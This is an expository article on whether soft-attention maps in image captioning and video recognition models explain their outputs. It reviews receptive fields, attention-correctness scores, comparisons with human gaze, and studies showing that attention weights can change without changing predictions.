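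Attention also has a second, smaller role that resembles the design of Sharma and colleagues. Many groups now train a large video encoder without action labels and test it with an attentive probe, a small attention network that learns to identify the action from the encoder's output while the encoder's parameters stay fixed. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that its encoder, tested this way, beat leading alternatives on tasks that depend on motion and was competitive on those that depend on appearance.

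The probes vary in size. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) uses a single layer, while *OmniStream* (2026) follows V-JEPA 2 in using four transformer blocks with 16 attention heads each. A large probe could learn much of the task itself, which would make the score a weaker measure of the encoder. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) therefore gives every encoder the same probe of two layers and 8 heads, with about 15.9 million parameters, roughly 5% as many as the encoders.

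## What were the attention maps taken to show?

Soft attention modestly improved captioning and action recognition. Both Xu and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues also presented its attention maps as a way to understand what their models were doing.

### Drawing a map

For each word of a caption, the model computes 196 weights, which form a 14 by 14 grid. Neighbouring cells of the grid are 16 pixels apart in the image. Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid 16 times to the size of the image, smoothed it with a Gaussian filter and laid it over the photograph, with bright areas where the weights are large. (A Gaussian filter replaces each value with an average of the values around it, in which the nearest count most.)

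The filter hides the blocky edges of the cells, but it also spreads each cell's weight. If the filter's standard deviation is 16 pixels, the width of one cell, only about 14% of a cell's weight stays within that cell's square. The rest moves into the surrounding squares, so a single bright cell becomes a soft round patch. When such a patch seems to fit the outline of a frisbee, the roundness may come from the filter.

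Brightness can also mislead, because plotting software often rescales each map so that its smallest value appears black and its largest white. If attention were spread evenly over the 196 cells, each weight would be 1/196, or about 0.005. After rescaling, a nearly even map with weights from 0.004 to 0.007 can look as sharply focused as one with weights from 0 to 0.5.

The map also covers only part of the photograph. Liu and colleagues, who followed the original set-up, resized each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels and kept the central 224-by-224 square. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels loses about 43% of its area. If a caption mentions something in the discarded margin, the map cannot highlight it.

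### What one cell stands for

A cell occupies a 16-pixel square on the drawing, but its region vector depends on a much larger area, the receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ s₂ … sₗ₋₁)

Here kₗ is the filter width in layer l, and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves between outputs. VGG's convolutional layers have width 3 and stride 1, and its pooling steps have width 2 and stride 2. Each layer therefore adds (kₗ − 1) times the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in its input. Xu and colleagues took their region vectors from the last convolutional layer of the 19-layer VGG, before the final pooling.

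| Layers | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Added by the convolutions | Added by the pooling that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 convolutional layers | 1 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 1 |
| Next 2 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 2 |
| Next 4 | 4 | 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 | 4 |
| Next 4 | 8 | 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 | 8 |
| Last 4 | 16 | 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 | not included |

Starting from 1 pixel, the convolutions add 236 pixels and the poolings add 15, so the receptive field is 252 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image.

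Most of these fields run off the edge of the picture, so only the four central cells can depend on every pixel. A corner cell can depend on a square of 134 by 134 pixels, about 36% of the image. Even cells in opposite corners share a square 44 pixels wide in the middle. Xu and colleagues noted the heavy overlap.

The 252 pixels are an upper limit, and the pixels inside it don't count equally. In a row of pixels, three layers of filters three positions wide give a receptive field of seven pixels. The middle pixel has 7 paths through the layers to the output, its neighbours have 6, the next pair 3 and the outermost pair 1. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has 1.

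Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly like a Gaussian curve. They called the area with a noticeable influence the effective receptive field. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field's width grows in proportion to the number of layers, so four times as many layers make the effective field only about twice as wide.

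Luo and colleagues also measured the effective field by calculating how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output at the centre. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 afterwards. The same proportion would give VGG an effective field of about 75 pixels, nearly five cells wide. This is a rough guess and probably too low, because ResNet has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, and Luo and colleagues found that such shortcuts shrink the effective field.

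A weight on one cell therefore applies to a soft-edged area several cells wide. Luo and colleagues wrote that Xu and colleagues had assumed a Gaussian shape "without justification". Luo and colleagues' own result provides that justification, but the blur on an attention map shows the area that influences a cell only if the blur is as wide as the cell's effective receptive field.

The maps of Sharma and colleagues are coarser, with cells 32 pixels apart. They used GoogLeNet. For a successor to that network, Inception-v2, Araujo and colleagues report a theoretical receptive field of 699 pixels, about three times the width of a frame.

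### Captions and a woman with a clock

Xu and colleagues wrote that the alignments between words and places in the image matched "human intuition" very strongly. On the paper's project page, they also compared the model with the way human vision fixates. Earlier systems that linked words to places had relied on object detectors to propose the places. Xu and colleagues argued that attention was more flexible because it could also highlight areas that were not objects.

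"Show, Attend and Tell" also claimed that the maps could help explain mistakes. For one photograph, the soft model produced the wrong caption "a woman holding a clock in her hand". A reader would naturally take the map to mean that the model attended to the thing in her hand and mistook it for a clock.

The hard model described the same photograph as a woman holding a donut. Both models received the same region vectors, so the difference between a clock and a donut must have arisen in the decoders, which either weighted the regions differently or used the result differently. An attention map shows only the weights, so it can suggest where a mistake began but not why the decoder produced the word "clock".

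### Golf balls, blue floors and backgrounds

Sharma and colleagues read their maps in the same way. In a golf clip, the weight fell on the ball, the club and the player, which, they wrote, "allows the model to correctly recognize the activity". At 30 frames per second, the weight stayed on them. At 6 frames per second, the ball and the club soon disappeared and the weight then moved around the frame, which they interpreted as a search for the missing objects.

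One clip showed people playing soccer on a basketball court. The model put most of its attention weight on the background, including the light blue floor, and classified the clip as "diving". Readers can easily infer that it mistook the floor for a swimming pool. When Sharma and colleagues specified a different sequence of glimpses by hand, the model classified the clip as "volleyball spiking", which was also wrong.

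In other clips, the model attended to the background and answered correctly. Sharma and colleagues explained that the people were often too far away to make out, so the model inferred the activity from the setting, such as a basketball court. In one clip of somebody kicking a ball, the model attended to the action but answered "somersault".

| | Weight on the action | Weight elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
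| Correct answer | Golf: the model found the relevant objects | Court in the background: the model used the setting |
| Wrong answer | Kick misread as a somersault: the model failed despite attending to the right place | Blue floor misread as diving: the model attended to the wrong place |

Each combination has a sensible interpretation, so no single map could have been evidence against the method, but counts of how often each combination occurred might have been. Suppose the weight lay on the action in 70% of the clips that the model classified correctly and in 70% of those it got wrong. The maps would then not help explain its mistakes, yet there would still be a convincing example for every box in the table.

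Readers can easily infer too much from an attention map. In one clip, the weight settled between a man and a woman before they kissed, and Sharma and colleagues wrote that the model seemed to anticipate the kiss. But the LSTM's starting state comes from the average of all 30 frames in a block, so it may already have contained information from frames that showed the kiss. The space between two people is also often near the middle of a film shot, and this model can learn to favour a location regardless of what is there.

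### Four claims in one picture

When the attention map for the word "frisbee" is bright over the frisbee in the image, a reader can draw at least four conclusions, and the papers moved between them without distinguishing them.

| Claim | What it means for "frisbee" | Do the pictures support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weight lies here | The cells in this area had the largest weights when the model produced the word | Yes, apart from distortions due to blurring and rescaling |
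| The named object is here | The bright area contains a frisbee | Yes for the printed examples, where anyone can check; not for the model in general |
| The model used this region | With this region's contribution changed or removed, the model would have been less likely to produce the word | No; this takes an experiment |
| This is why it gave this output | What the region looked like made the model choose "frisbee" over other words | No; this also requires ruling out other causes, such as the usual wording of captions |

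Attention maps can't establish that the model used the highlighted region, because the decoder's memory, the previous word and the gate also affect the output but don't appear in them.

Even a region that affected the output might not explain it. If the model needed a patch of grass to produce "frisbee", it used the grass, but a satisfactory explanation would also have to cover why the grass led to "frisbee" and not "cow".

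Sharma and colleagues ran one small experiment to test whether the model's output depended on its attention weights. In a clip of soccer juggling, the model placed most of the weight on the white lines of the field and answered "tennis swinging". When the researchers replaced the parameters of the location softmax with random numbers, the map changed but the answer did not. So the model could make the mistake without concentrating weight on the lines, although their resemblance to the lines of a tennis court is the obvious explanation for it.

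Next they trained only those parameters, on that single clip, until the model gave the right answer, and the weight moved to the player's legs. Since everything else in the model stayed the same, the weights can clearly affect the output. But training could adjust all 25,088 values in the softmax (49 vectors of 512 numbers) to find a map that produced the correct label. The result is evidence that a helpful map existed for this clip, but much weaker evidence that the model relied on its original map. Sharma and colleagues reported no such test over a whole dataset.

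The evidence for the claim about named objects was a set of selected examples. Neither paper reported how the examples were chosen or how often the weight fell on the relevant object. Liu and colleagues made this criticism in 2016, and added that the maps from attention models for answering questions about images hadn't been measured either. They printed a caption in which the map for "shovel" did not match the shovel, then measured the agreement between maps and objects over a whole test set.

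### How the reading spread

Kyunghyun Cho, who co-wrote the translation and captioning papers, explained attention to programmers in *Introduction to Neural Machine Translation with GPUs (part 3)* (2015). He described a weight as the probability that the decoder selects a particular input, and noted that the model learned its alignments without being given examples of them. He then presented the captioning model as the same method applied to images. The weights are literally selection probabilities in hard attention, but only by analogy in soft attention.

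Other researchers dropped the qualifications. When Sharma and colleagues introduced their own model, they stated that the captioning model "actually looks at the respective objects" when it generates a description. *Fine-grained and Semantic-guided Visual Attention for Image Captioning* criticises the coarse grid, yet describes attention as picking out the semantically related regions. In *Convolutional Image Captioning* (2018), Aneja, Deshpande and Schwing wrote of their supplementary figures that the model attends to the bright regions for each word and that darker regions receive no attention.

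Softmax attention gives some weight even to regions that look dark on the map. If one of 196 cells has 20% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, each of the others has about 0.4% and looks black beside the bright one, but together they contribute 80% of the weight in the context vector.

Researchers working on text did much the same. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) lists papers from 2016 to 2018 that used attention weights to explain or debug a model's decisions, or to find the important features of a dataset.

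*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) distinguishes between using the weights to check whether a model focuses on parts of the input already known to be important and using them to infer which parts are important. The second use assumes that the model focuses on the important parts, which is what the first is meant to check. The survey says that weights on the wrong parts can help diagnose a problem, but warns that the weights otherwise give only plausible explanations.

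The older interpretation is still common in teaching material. A captioning tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning, says the attention weights will show "what parts of the image the model is looking at". The tutorial's model is a transformer, so each word has more than one attention map.

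## Do the maps match the objects named and the places people look?

Readers can see whether the bright patch in a printed attention map lies on the object named, such as a frisbee. To check a whole test set, researchers need a record of where the patch should be. Some have used boxes that people drew around the objects named in captions, and others have recorded where people looked while doing the same task as the model.

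### Attention correctness

Liu and colleagues took their boxes from Flickr30k Entities, an extension of Flickr30k in which annotators marked the region that each noun phrase in a caption describes. They defined attention correctness as the share of a word's attention weight that falls inside the box:

AC(yₜ) = Σᵢ αₜᵢ, summed over the positions i inside the box.

If the box covers four cells with weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, the correctness is their sum, 0.54, and the remaining 0.46 of the weight lies outside the box.

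A phrase such as "a group of people" has one map per word, but it is unclear where the map for "of" should be bright. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each phrase the highest score among its words. This favours maps that change from word to word, because uniform attention scores the same for every word and gains nothing from taking the highest. They reported that using the average instead did not affect their main conclusions.

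They tested the soft model of Xu and colleagues on 1,000 Flickr30k images. First they made it reproduce the human captions by feeding it the correct words, which gave 14,566 noun phrases before they dropped those without a usable box. Then they let it write its own captions and kept only the 909 phrases that also appeared, word for word, in a human caption of the same image. For example, if the model wrote "a dog jumping over a hurdle" and a person had written "a cat jumping over a hurdle", only "a hurdle" counted.

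The baseline was a map with equal weight everywhere, whose score is the area of the box divided by the area of the image. The soft model scored 0.384 on the human captions, compared with 0.321 for uniform attention, and 0.520 on the generated captions, compared with 0.400. Uniform attention scored higher on the generated captions because the phrases that the model and a person both wrote tended to describe larger things.

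The maps matched the boxes better than an even spread of weight would, but on the human captions over 60% of the weight fell outside the box on average. Object size matters a lot, so the table splits the boxes for the generated captions into three equal groups by size. The last column shows results for a version of the model that Liu and colleagues trained on the boxes.

| Size of box | Uniform attention | Soft attention | Soft attention trained on boxes |
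|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.120 | 0.248 | 0.368 |
| Medium | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.612 |
| Large | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.826 |

Small boxes are a better test than large ones, because more attention falls inside a large box by chance. For small boxes, the soft model put only a quarter of its attention weight on the object, though that was twice what chance would give.

Some of that misplaced weight may be harmless, because neighbouring region vectors overlap. But the uniform baseline is easy to beat. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a map that always favoured the centre would probably beat it too. Liu and colleagues did not test such a map.

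### Scoring words and regions together

In *Faithful Attention Explainer*, Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci (2024) repeat one explanation for the misplaced weight, which is that the soft model can tie the current word to the wrong region because it computes its map from a hidden state that contains only past words.

The model that Pedersoli, Lucas and colleagues built avoids this. In *Areas of Attention for Image Captioning* (2016), they scored every combination of a vocabulary word w and a region r, given the hidden state h:

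s(w, r, h) = (fit of w with h) + (fit of w with r) + (fit of r with h),

plus a constant for each word and each region. A softmax over all the pairs gives their joint probabilities. Adding these up over the regions gives the probability of each word, and adding them up over the words gives the weight of each region. The middle term lets the model learn that "frisbee" goes with a certain kind of region vector, and it learns this from captions alone, without boxes.

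Following the procedure of Liu and colleagues, they got these scores for attention correctness:

| Model | Human captions | Generated captions |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 0.384 | 0.520 |
| Soft attention trained on boxes | 0.433 | 0.579 |
| Pedersoli and colleagues, trained on Flickr30k | 0.402 | 0.611 |
| Pedersoli and colleagues, trained on COCO | 0.424 | 0.685 |

The lead on the generated captions is hard to interpret because each model is scored on matching phrases from its own captions, and Pedersoli and colleagues gave no uniform score for theirs. If their phrases described larger objects, part of the lead would come from the larger boxes. On the human captions, where every model is scored on the same phrases, the advantage over ordinary soft attention is 2 to 4 points. That is still a real result, as was VideoLSTM's success in locating actions, because neither model used boxes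 in training.

### Training the weights on boxes

Liu and colleagues took the more direct route and told the model where to put its weight. For a word with a box, they built a target map β by dividing the weight evenly over the cells in the box, and added a penalty to the loss:

−Σᵢ βₜᵢ log αₜᵢ.

Suppose the box covers four cells, so each has a target of 0.25. If the model gives each cell a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. At 0.2 each, it falls to 1.61, and at 0.25 each, with no weight outside the box, it reaches its minimum of 1.39. Words without a box, such as "is", add nothing to the penalty.

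COCO has no boxes linked to caption words, but it has outlines of objects from 80 classes. Liu and colleagues compared the word vector of each noun in a caption (a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts) with that of each class name, and used the outlines of the classes that were close enough as the word's target. This produced some bad targets. "Girl" and "woman" both matched the class "person", so in a picture of a girl and a woman, the target for each word covered both people. "Kitchen" matched "spoon" and "oven", so they gave scene words an even target over the whole image.

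On Flickr30k, the training raised correctness from 0.384 to 0.433 on human captions and from 0.520 to 0.579 on generated ones. The gain was largest for small objects. Caption scores rose less. BLEU-4 went from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO, while METEOR went from 19.10 to 19.21 on Flickr30k and from 24.46 to 24.78 on COCO. Two implementations of the same soft model differed by 2.6 BLEU-4 points on COCO, so gains of less than one point are weak evidence that better maps make better captions.

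### Why better maps go with better captions

Liu and colleagues also sorted the ordinary soft model's captions into three equal groups by attention correctness.

| Attention correctness | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| High | 28.1 | 23.01 |
| Middle | 26.1 | 21.94 |
| Low | 25.4 | 21.14 |

They concluded that "higher attention correctness means better captioning performance". The two do rise together in the table, but this doesn't show that the captions were better because the weight was in the right place.

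Another explanation is that some photographs are easier than others. If a man fills most of the frame, the caption is easy to write, and correctness will be high even if the model spreads its attention evenly, since uniform attention scores 0.736 on large boxes. In a photograph of a street market with a small dog in one corner, a good caption and high correctness are both harder to achieve. The three groups therefore probably differ in their photographs, and Liu and colleagues did not compare captions for boxes of the same size.

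A sensible map may also accompany a sensible word without having helped to produce it. The hidden state determines the map and, to a large extent, the next word, so when the caption so far is on the right track, the hidden state may lead to both. Testing whether the map helped requires holding the photograph and the words fixed and changing only the attention weights.

### Sharpening a blurred photograph

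A box shows where an object is, which may not be where a person would look. For *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected attention maps from people. Online workers saw a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and rubbed the mouse over the parts that someone would need to see clearly to answer the question. Each stroke sharpened the image a little more, and the sharpened parts make up the human attention map.

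Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and tested each by having other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. When the people sharpening the images knew the answer but had not seen the original photograph, the others answered 78.7% of questions correctly. The figure was 75.2% when those doing the sharpening did not know the answer, and 71.2% when they knew it and had also seen the photograph. People shown the full photograph got 80.0%, so they did almost as well with the best version of the task. Das and colleagues used that version to collect maps for about 60,000 questions.

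To compare a model's map with a person's, they reduced both to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells in each by attention, and computed the correlation between the rankings. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If the maps had four cells and the rankings differed only in the order of the top two, the correlation would be 0.8. Only the order counts, so a nearly even map and a sharply peaked one get the same score if they rank the cells alike.

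They tested a stacked attention network, which applies soft attention twice, and a co-attention network, which computes separate maps for the words, the phrases and the whole question. They also tested a general saliency model by Judd and colleagues, which had no access to the question and was trained to predict where people look in a photograph when they have no task. The table gives the correlations on all the test questions and on those left after an adjustment for centre bias.

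| Map | All questions | Centre-biased human maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| General saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not given |

Across all the questions, a saliency model that wasn't given the question produced maps that matched the human ones about twice as well as those of attention models that were given it. Much of this match comes from the saliency and human maps both tending to be bright near the centre of the image. An artificial map that was bright only in the middle had a correlation of 0.877 with the saliency model's maps and 0.458 with the human ones. The correlation with the human maps was well above that of any of the attention models.

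Das and colleagues then removed every human map that correlated positively with the artificial centre map. The saliency model fell from first place to last, and the co-attention map for the whole question ranked first. Das and colleagues found this promising, but the adjustment almost guarantees that the saliency model will do badly. It keeps only the cases in which people looked away from the centre, and a map that is nearly a copy of the centre map can hardly score above zero on those. The attention models' correlation with the remaining human maps was at most 0.114, so they carried only a little information about where people look for a given question.

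Das and colleagues also noticed that the more accurate network matched people slightly better. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 58.9% for the other network, and its best correlation was 0.264, compared with 0.249. This could easily be chance, since there were only two networks and the correlations differed by 0.015. One of the more accurate network's maps also scored lower than the less accurate network's best.

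### Eye movements during captioning

Rubbing a blurred image with a mouse is slower and more deliberate than looking. *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) recorded eye movements instead. A camera tracked the eyes of five people as they described 1,000 photographs aloud, spending an average of 6.8 seconds on each.

People fixated 96% of the objects they described, but they described only 44% of the objects they fixated. We therefore could not tell, even from a perfect copy of human gaze, which of the fixated objects a caption was about.

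He and colleagues averaged the soft model's maps over all the words of a caption and compared the result with the fixations. Their main measure rescales a map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A score of 0 is chance. The soft model scored 1.128, and SalGAN, a saliency model trained on where people look when they view pictures without a task, scored 1.618. SalGAN was never trained to write captions, but it predicted where people look while describing a picture better than the captioning model did.

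The order in which people and the model attended to parts of the picture also matched poorly. He and colleagues cut the eye movements into half-second pieces and stretched the human and model sequences to align them as closely as possible. The average distance was still 0.8, on a scale from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with no overlap. Some mismatch is expected, since people often scanned the picture in silence before they began to speak, while the model has to produce a word at each step.

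They also computed, image by image, whether the soft model's captions were better when its maps were closer to human gaze. The correlation with CIDEr was 0.01 for where people looked and −0.05 for the order in which they looked. This fits poorly with the table of Liu and colleagues, in which captions with higher attention correctness scored better. The two measures differ, since people look at more than they name. But attention correctness also rises with the size of the object, while the gaze measure has no such built-in link. The different results are therefore what one would expect if easy photographs explain the pattern in Liu and colleagues' table.

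Human gaze can still be useful in building a captioning model. He and colleagues trained a network to predict where people look while captioning, used it to select image regions, and applied soft attention only to those regions. The CIDEr score on COCO rose from 81.0 to 90.7. Predicting the gaze of people who had no captioning task gave most of the gain, reaching 88.9. Human gaze may account for only part of the improvement, because the new model also extracted fresh features around each selected location and was not compared with one that selected locations at random.

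### Gaze and newer models

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of the 2015 design in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They trained four captioning models on the same data, pairing each of two image encoders (a convolutional network and a vision transformer) with each of two decoders (an LSTM with the soft attention of Bahdanau and colleagues, and a transformer). They then recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 COCO photographs. Some participants described the scene, and others described what a person in the photograph was paying attention to.

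For each photograph, Christian and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the model's map and each person's gaze. They took the average correlation between two people as the ceiling, which was only 0.248 in the description task and 0.272 in the other task. The table gives the scores as percentages of that ceiling, before and after correcting for people's tendency to look at the middle of a photograph. For the transformers, which have many attention heads, they used the head that best matched human gaze on other photographs.

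| Map | Describe the scene | Corrected for centre | Describe a person's attention | Corrected for centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network and LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| Convolutional network and transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| Vision transformer and LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| Vision transformer and transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Average gaze on the other 199 photographs | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
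| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |

Soft attention with an LSTM, the older design, beat both transformers that Christian and colleagues trained and came close to Molmo, a vision-language model with about 100 times as many parameters. But in the description task, the average gaze on other photographs, which contains no information about the photograph being described, beat all four models. In the other task, outlines of the people did better. After the correction for the centre, the LSTM models fell from 81–89% of the ceiling to 54–68%, while Molmo fell only from 94% to 89% in the first task and from 86% to 78% in the second. The LSTM and transformer decoders also differ in size and depth, so the attention mechanism may not be the only reason for the gap between them.

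The LSTM models' maps were also almost flat. Human gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 of the 196 cells, while the soft attention weights were spread over about 195, so a typical weight differed from an equal share by only about 10%. The rank correlation doesn't measure this, because it uses only the order of the cells. These figures are for maps averaged over the whole caption, and the map for a single word could be sharper. But the maps for ten words could average out this evenly only if each covered some 20 cells without overlapping the others, or more cells with overlap. Christian and colleagues suggest that flat maps may even have an advantage, because people look around a picture to find out what is in it, and a flat map covers those exploratory glances.

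*Gaze-VLM* (2025) uses a training penalty to pull a vision-language model's attention towards human gaze in first-person video, much as Liu and colleagues trained attention to match boxes. The share of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42% to 68%, which the paper credits for better performance on its tasks.

How well a model matches people also depends on how one computes the map. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, combined the attention weights of all the layers with gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would affect the output. This raised the rank correlation with the human maps of Das and colleagues by over 46% compared with earlier methods. The method is applied after the model answers and doesn't change those answers, so the gain comes from the method and is little evidence that the model has become more like a person.

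Some studies with "attention" or "gaze" in the title don't examine attention weights. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked GPT-4o to predict where people would look in 33 scenes and found that its answers broadly corresponded to the gaze of ten people. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen and Gemma models had to point to every place they would examine, either to find a target or to remember the scene. Both studies treat the models' answers as their attention. A model could answer well because it has learned from text and pictures what people find interesting, regardless of its attention weights when it writes a caption. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), which trains models on gaze and compares the points they give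 with human fixations, states that its measure does not capture the model's internal attention.

### Matching people and being used

Even if people look at what matters for the task, a model whose attention map resembles theirs may not have used those parts of the image. A model whose map differs from theirs may still have used what matters.

A map can match where people look even if the model didn't use it. The average gaze map in the study by Christian and colleagues reaches 94% of the human ceiling, though no model uses it. Their soft attention maps reach 89%, but with weights this even, the context vector must be close to the plain average of the region vectors. The top-ranked regions barely count for more than the bottom-ranked ones, so the ranking can match where people look while having little effect on the caption.

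When a model is trained to match boxes or human gaze, a good match is weaker evidence that the model uses the regions it attends to. The match shows that the training penalty worked, but the decoder can still rely on its memory and on the words it has already generated. Testing whether the decoder uses the map requires looking at the output. Rong and colleagues did this by replacing a captioning model's attention weights with maps of human gaze on photographs of birds. The caption then mentioned "a white belly" at one fixation and a spotted breast at another. This was a single printed example, but it shows that the decoder responded to the map it was given.

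Conversely, a model can use a region that people would ignore. If it produces "frisbee" because of the thrower's raised arm, a map that is bright only on the arm is faithful but has an attention correctness of zero. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, found cases of this kind with a type of masking test, searching for the parts of an image whose removal most lowered the probability of a vision-language model's answer. When LLaVA-1.5 counted objects, it sometimes gave the right number while depending on irrelevant regions, and sometimes the wrong number while depending on relevant ones. They argue that human attention is not very relevant for analysing such models, because deep networks often reach their decisions by different means.

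There is no single correct map, even for people. Das and colleagues point out that if a patch containing a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", then any larger patch containing the cat is enough too. Choosing the smallest sufficient patch doesn't solve this, because people could probably still answer with some random pixels blacked out. A model whose map differs from the human one may have used a different part of the picture that was just as good. Comparing a model's map with a human one therefore tests whether the map is plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement is the wrong standard for faithfulness.

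## Can the weights change without changing the output?

In the four-region frisbee example, soft attention gave the dog's head 61% of the weight for the word "dog" and the dog's back 8%. Both regions have the vector (1, 0). If we swap their weights, the bright patch on the map moves from the head to the back, but the context vector is still (0.69, 0.22), so the decoder produces the same word with the same probability. The first map suggests that the model recognised the dog by its head, and the second by its back.

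### When a swap makes no difference

Swapping the weights of regions i and j changes the context vector by

(αᵢ − αⱼ)(aⱼ − aᵢ).

Swapping two regions' weights changes the context vector only slightly if the weights are similar or the region vectors are similar. The head and the frisbee differ in both weight and region vector, so swapping their weights changes the context vector from (0.69, 0.22) to (0.31, 0.61).

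Xu and colleagues' model always gives identical vectors identical weights, so it can't produce the exact case by itself. The vectors for the head and the back therefore differ in some of the numbers that the example leaves out, and swapping their weights leaves the output unchanged only if those differences don't affect the decoder. Sharma and colleagues' model scores each location separately, so it can give identical region vectors very different weights.

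Real captioning and video models often come close to the exact case. Neighbouring cells describe overlapping parts of the image, and a clear sky or a bare wall fills many cells with similar content. Girdhar and Ramanan suspected that nearly all the vectors in Inception networks are alike. The weights can also be nearly equal. Christian and colleagues found that attention weights averaged over a caption differed from an equal share by only about 10%, and shuffling such even weights would hardly change the weighted average of the vectors.

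Changes to many weights at once can also cancel out, and this is always possible when there are far more inputs than numbers in each vector. For a hospital report of 1,858 words, with 256 numbers per word, there are at least 1,601 independent ways to adjust the weights slightly without changing the context vector. An image with 196 regions and 512 numbers per region may allow only approximate cancellation.

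The context vector can change without changing the output, because a classifier or decoder often gives the same answer for many different vectors.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined how often this happens in models that process text. Their tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, deciding whether a hospital report recorded diabetes, and answering questions about news articles. In most of their models, an LSTM read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word, soft attention averaged the vectors, and a final layer turned the average into an answer.

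They reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of which words matter. They used two such measures: the gradient, which is how much the output would change after a tiny change to a word with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared the weights' ranking of the words with each measure's ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

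| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simple encoder in the last column processes each word separately, so each vector contains nothing about the neighbouring words. Its attention weights agreed with the gradients much better than the LSTM's did. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was because the LSTM's vector for one word can carry information from every other word, which a heat map over the words doesn't show.

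Second, they expected different weights to give a different answer. They shuffled the weights of each text at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one hostile film review, the model put a high weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by 0.006.

They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but leave the output almost the same. For classification, they allowed the output to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. On every task, they found adversarial weights with a divergence close to 0.69 for many texts. In the hostile review, the adversarial weights put the weight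 on "was" instead of "waste", and the probability stayed at 0.01.

The diabetes task was an exception. When a report recorded diabetes, changing the weights changed the answer considerably, probably because only a few words in the report indicated the diagnosis.

### Removing items until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify the vectors that matter most to the final layer, rather than the important words of the original text. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten possible answers. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero. They then rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, because a context vector much shorter than any in training might by itself cause strange behaviour.

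Some of their models attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of texts. This had more effect than removing a random sentence, as expected if the weights reflect importance. But often neither removal had much effect, partly because several sentences can each be enough to identify the topic.

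They therefore removed items one after another, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. If the ranking is good, a few removals should be enough. For comparison, they also ranked the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

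The encoder mattered here too. With a recurrent encoder and attention over words, the decision often changed only after a large part of the text was removed. Removing much less was enough with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its near neighbours, and even less was enough with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradients did. Serrano and Smith concluded that the weights are a noisy guide to importance.

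### The reply

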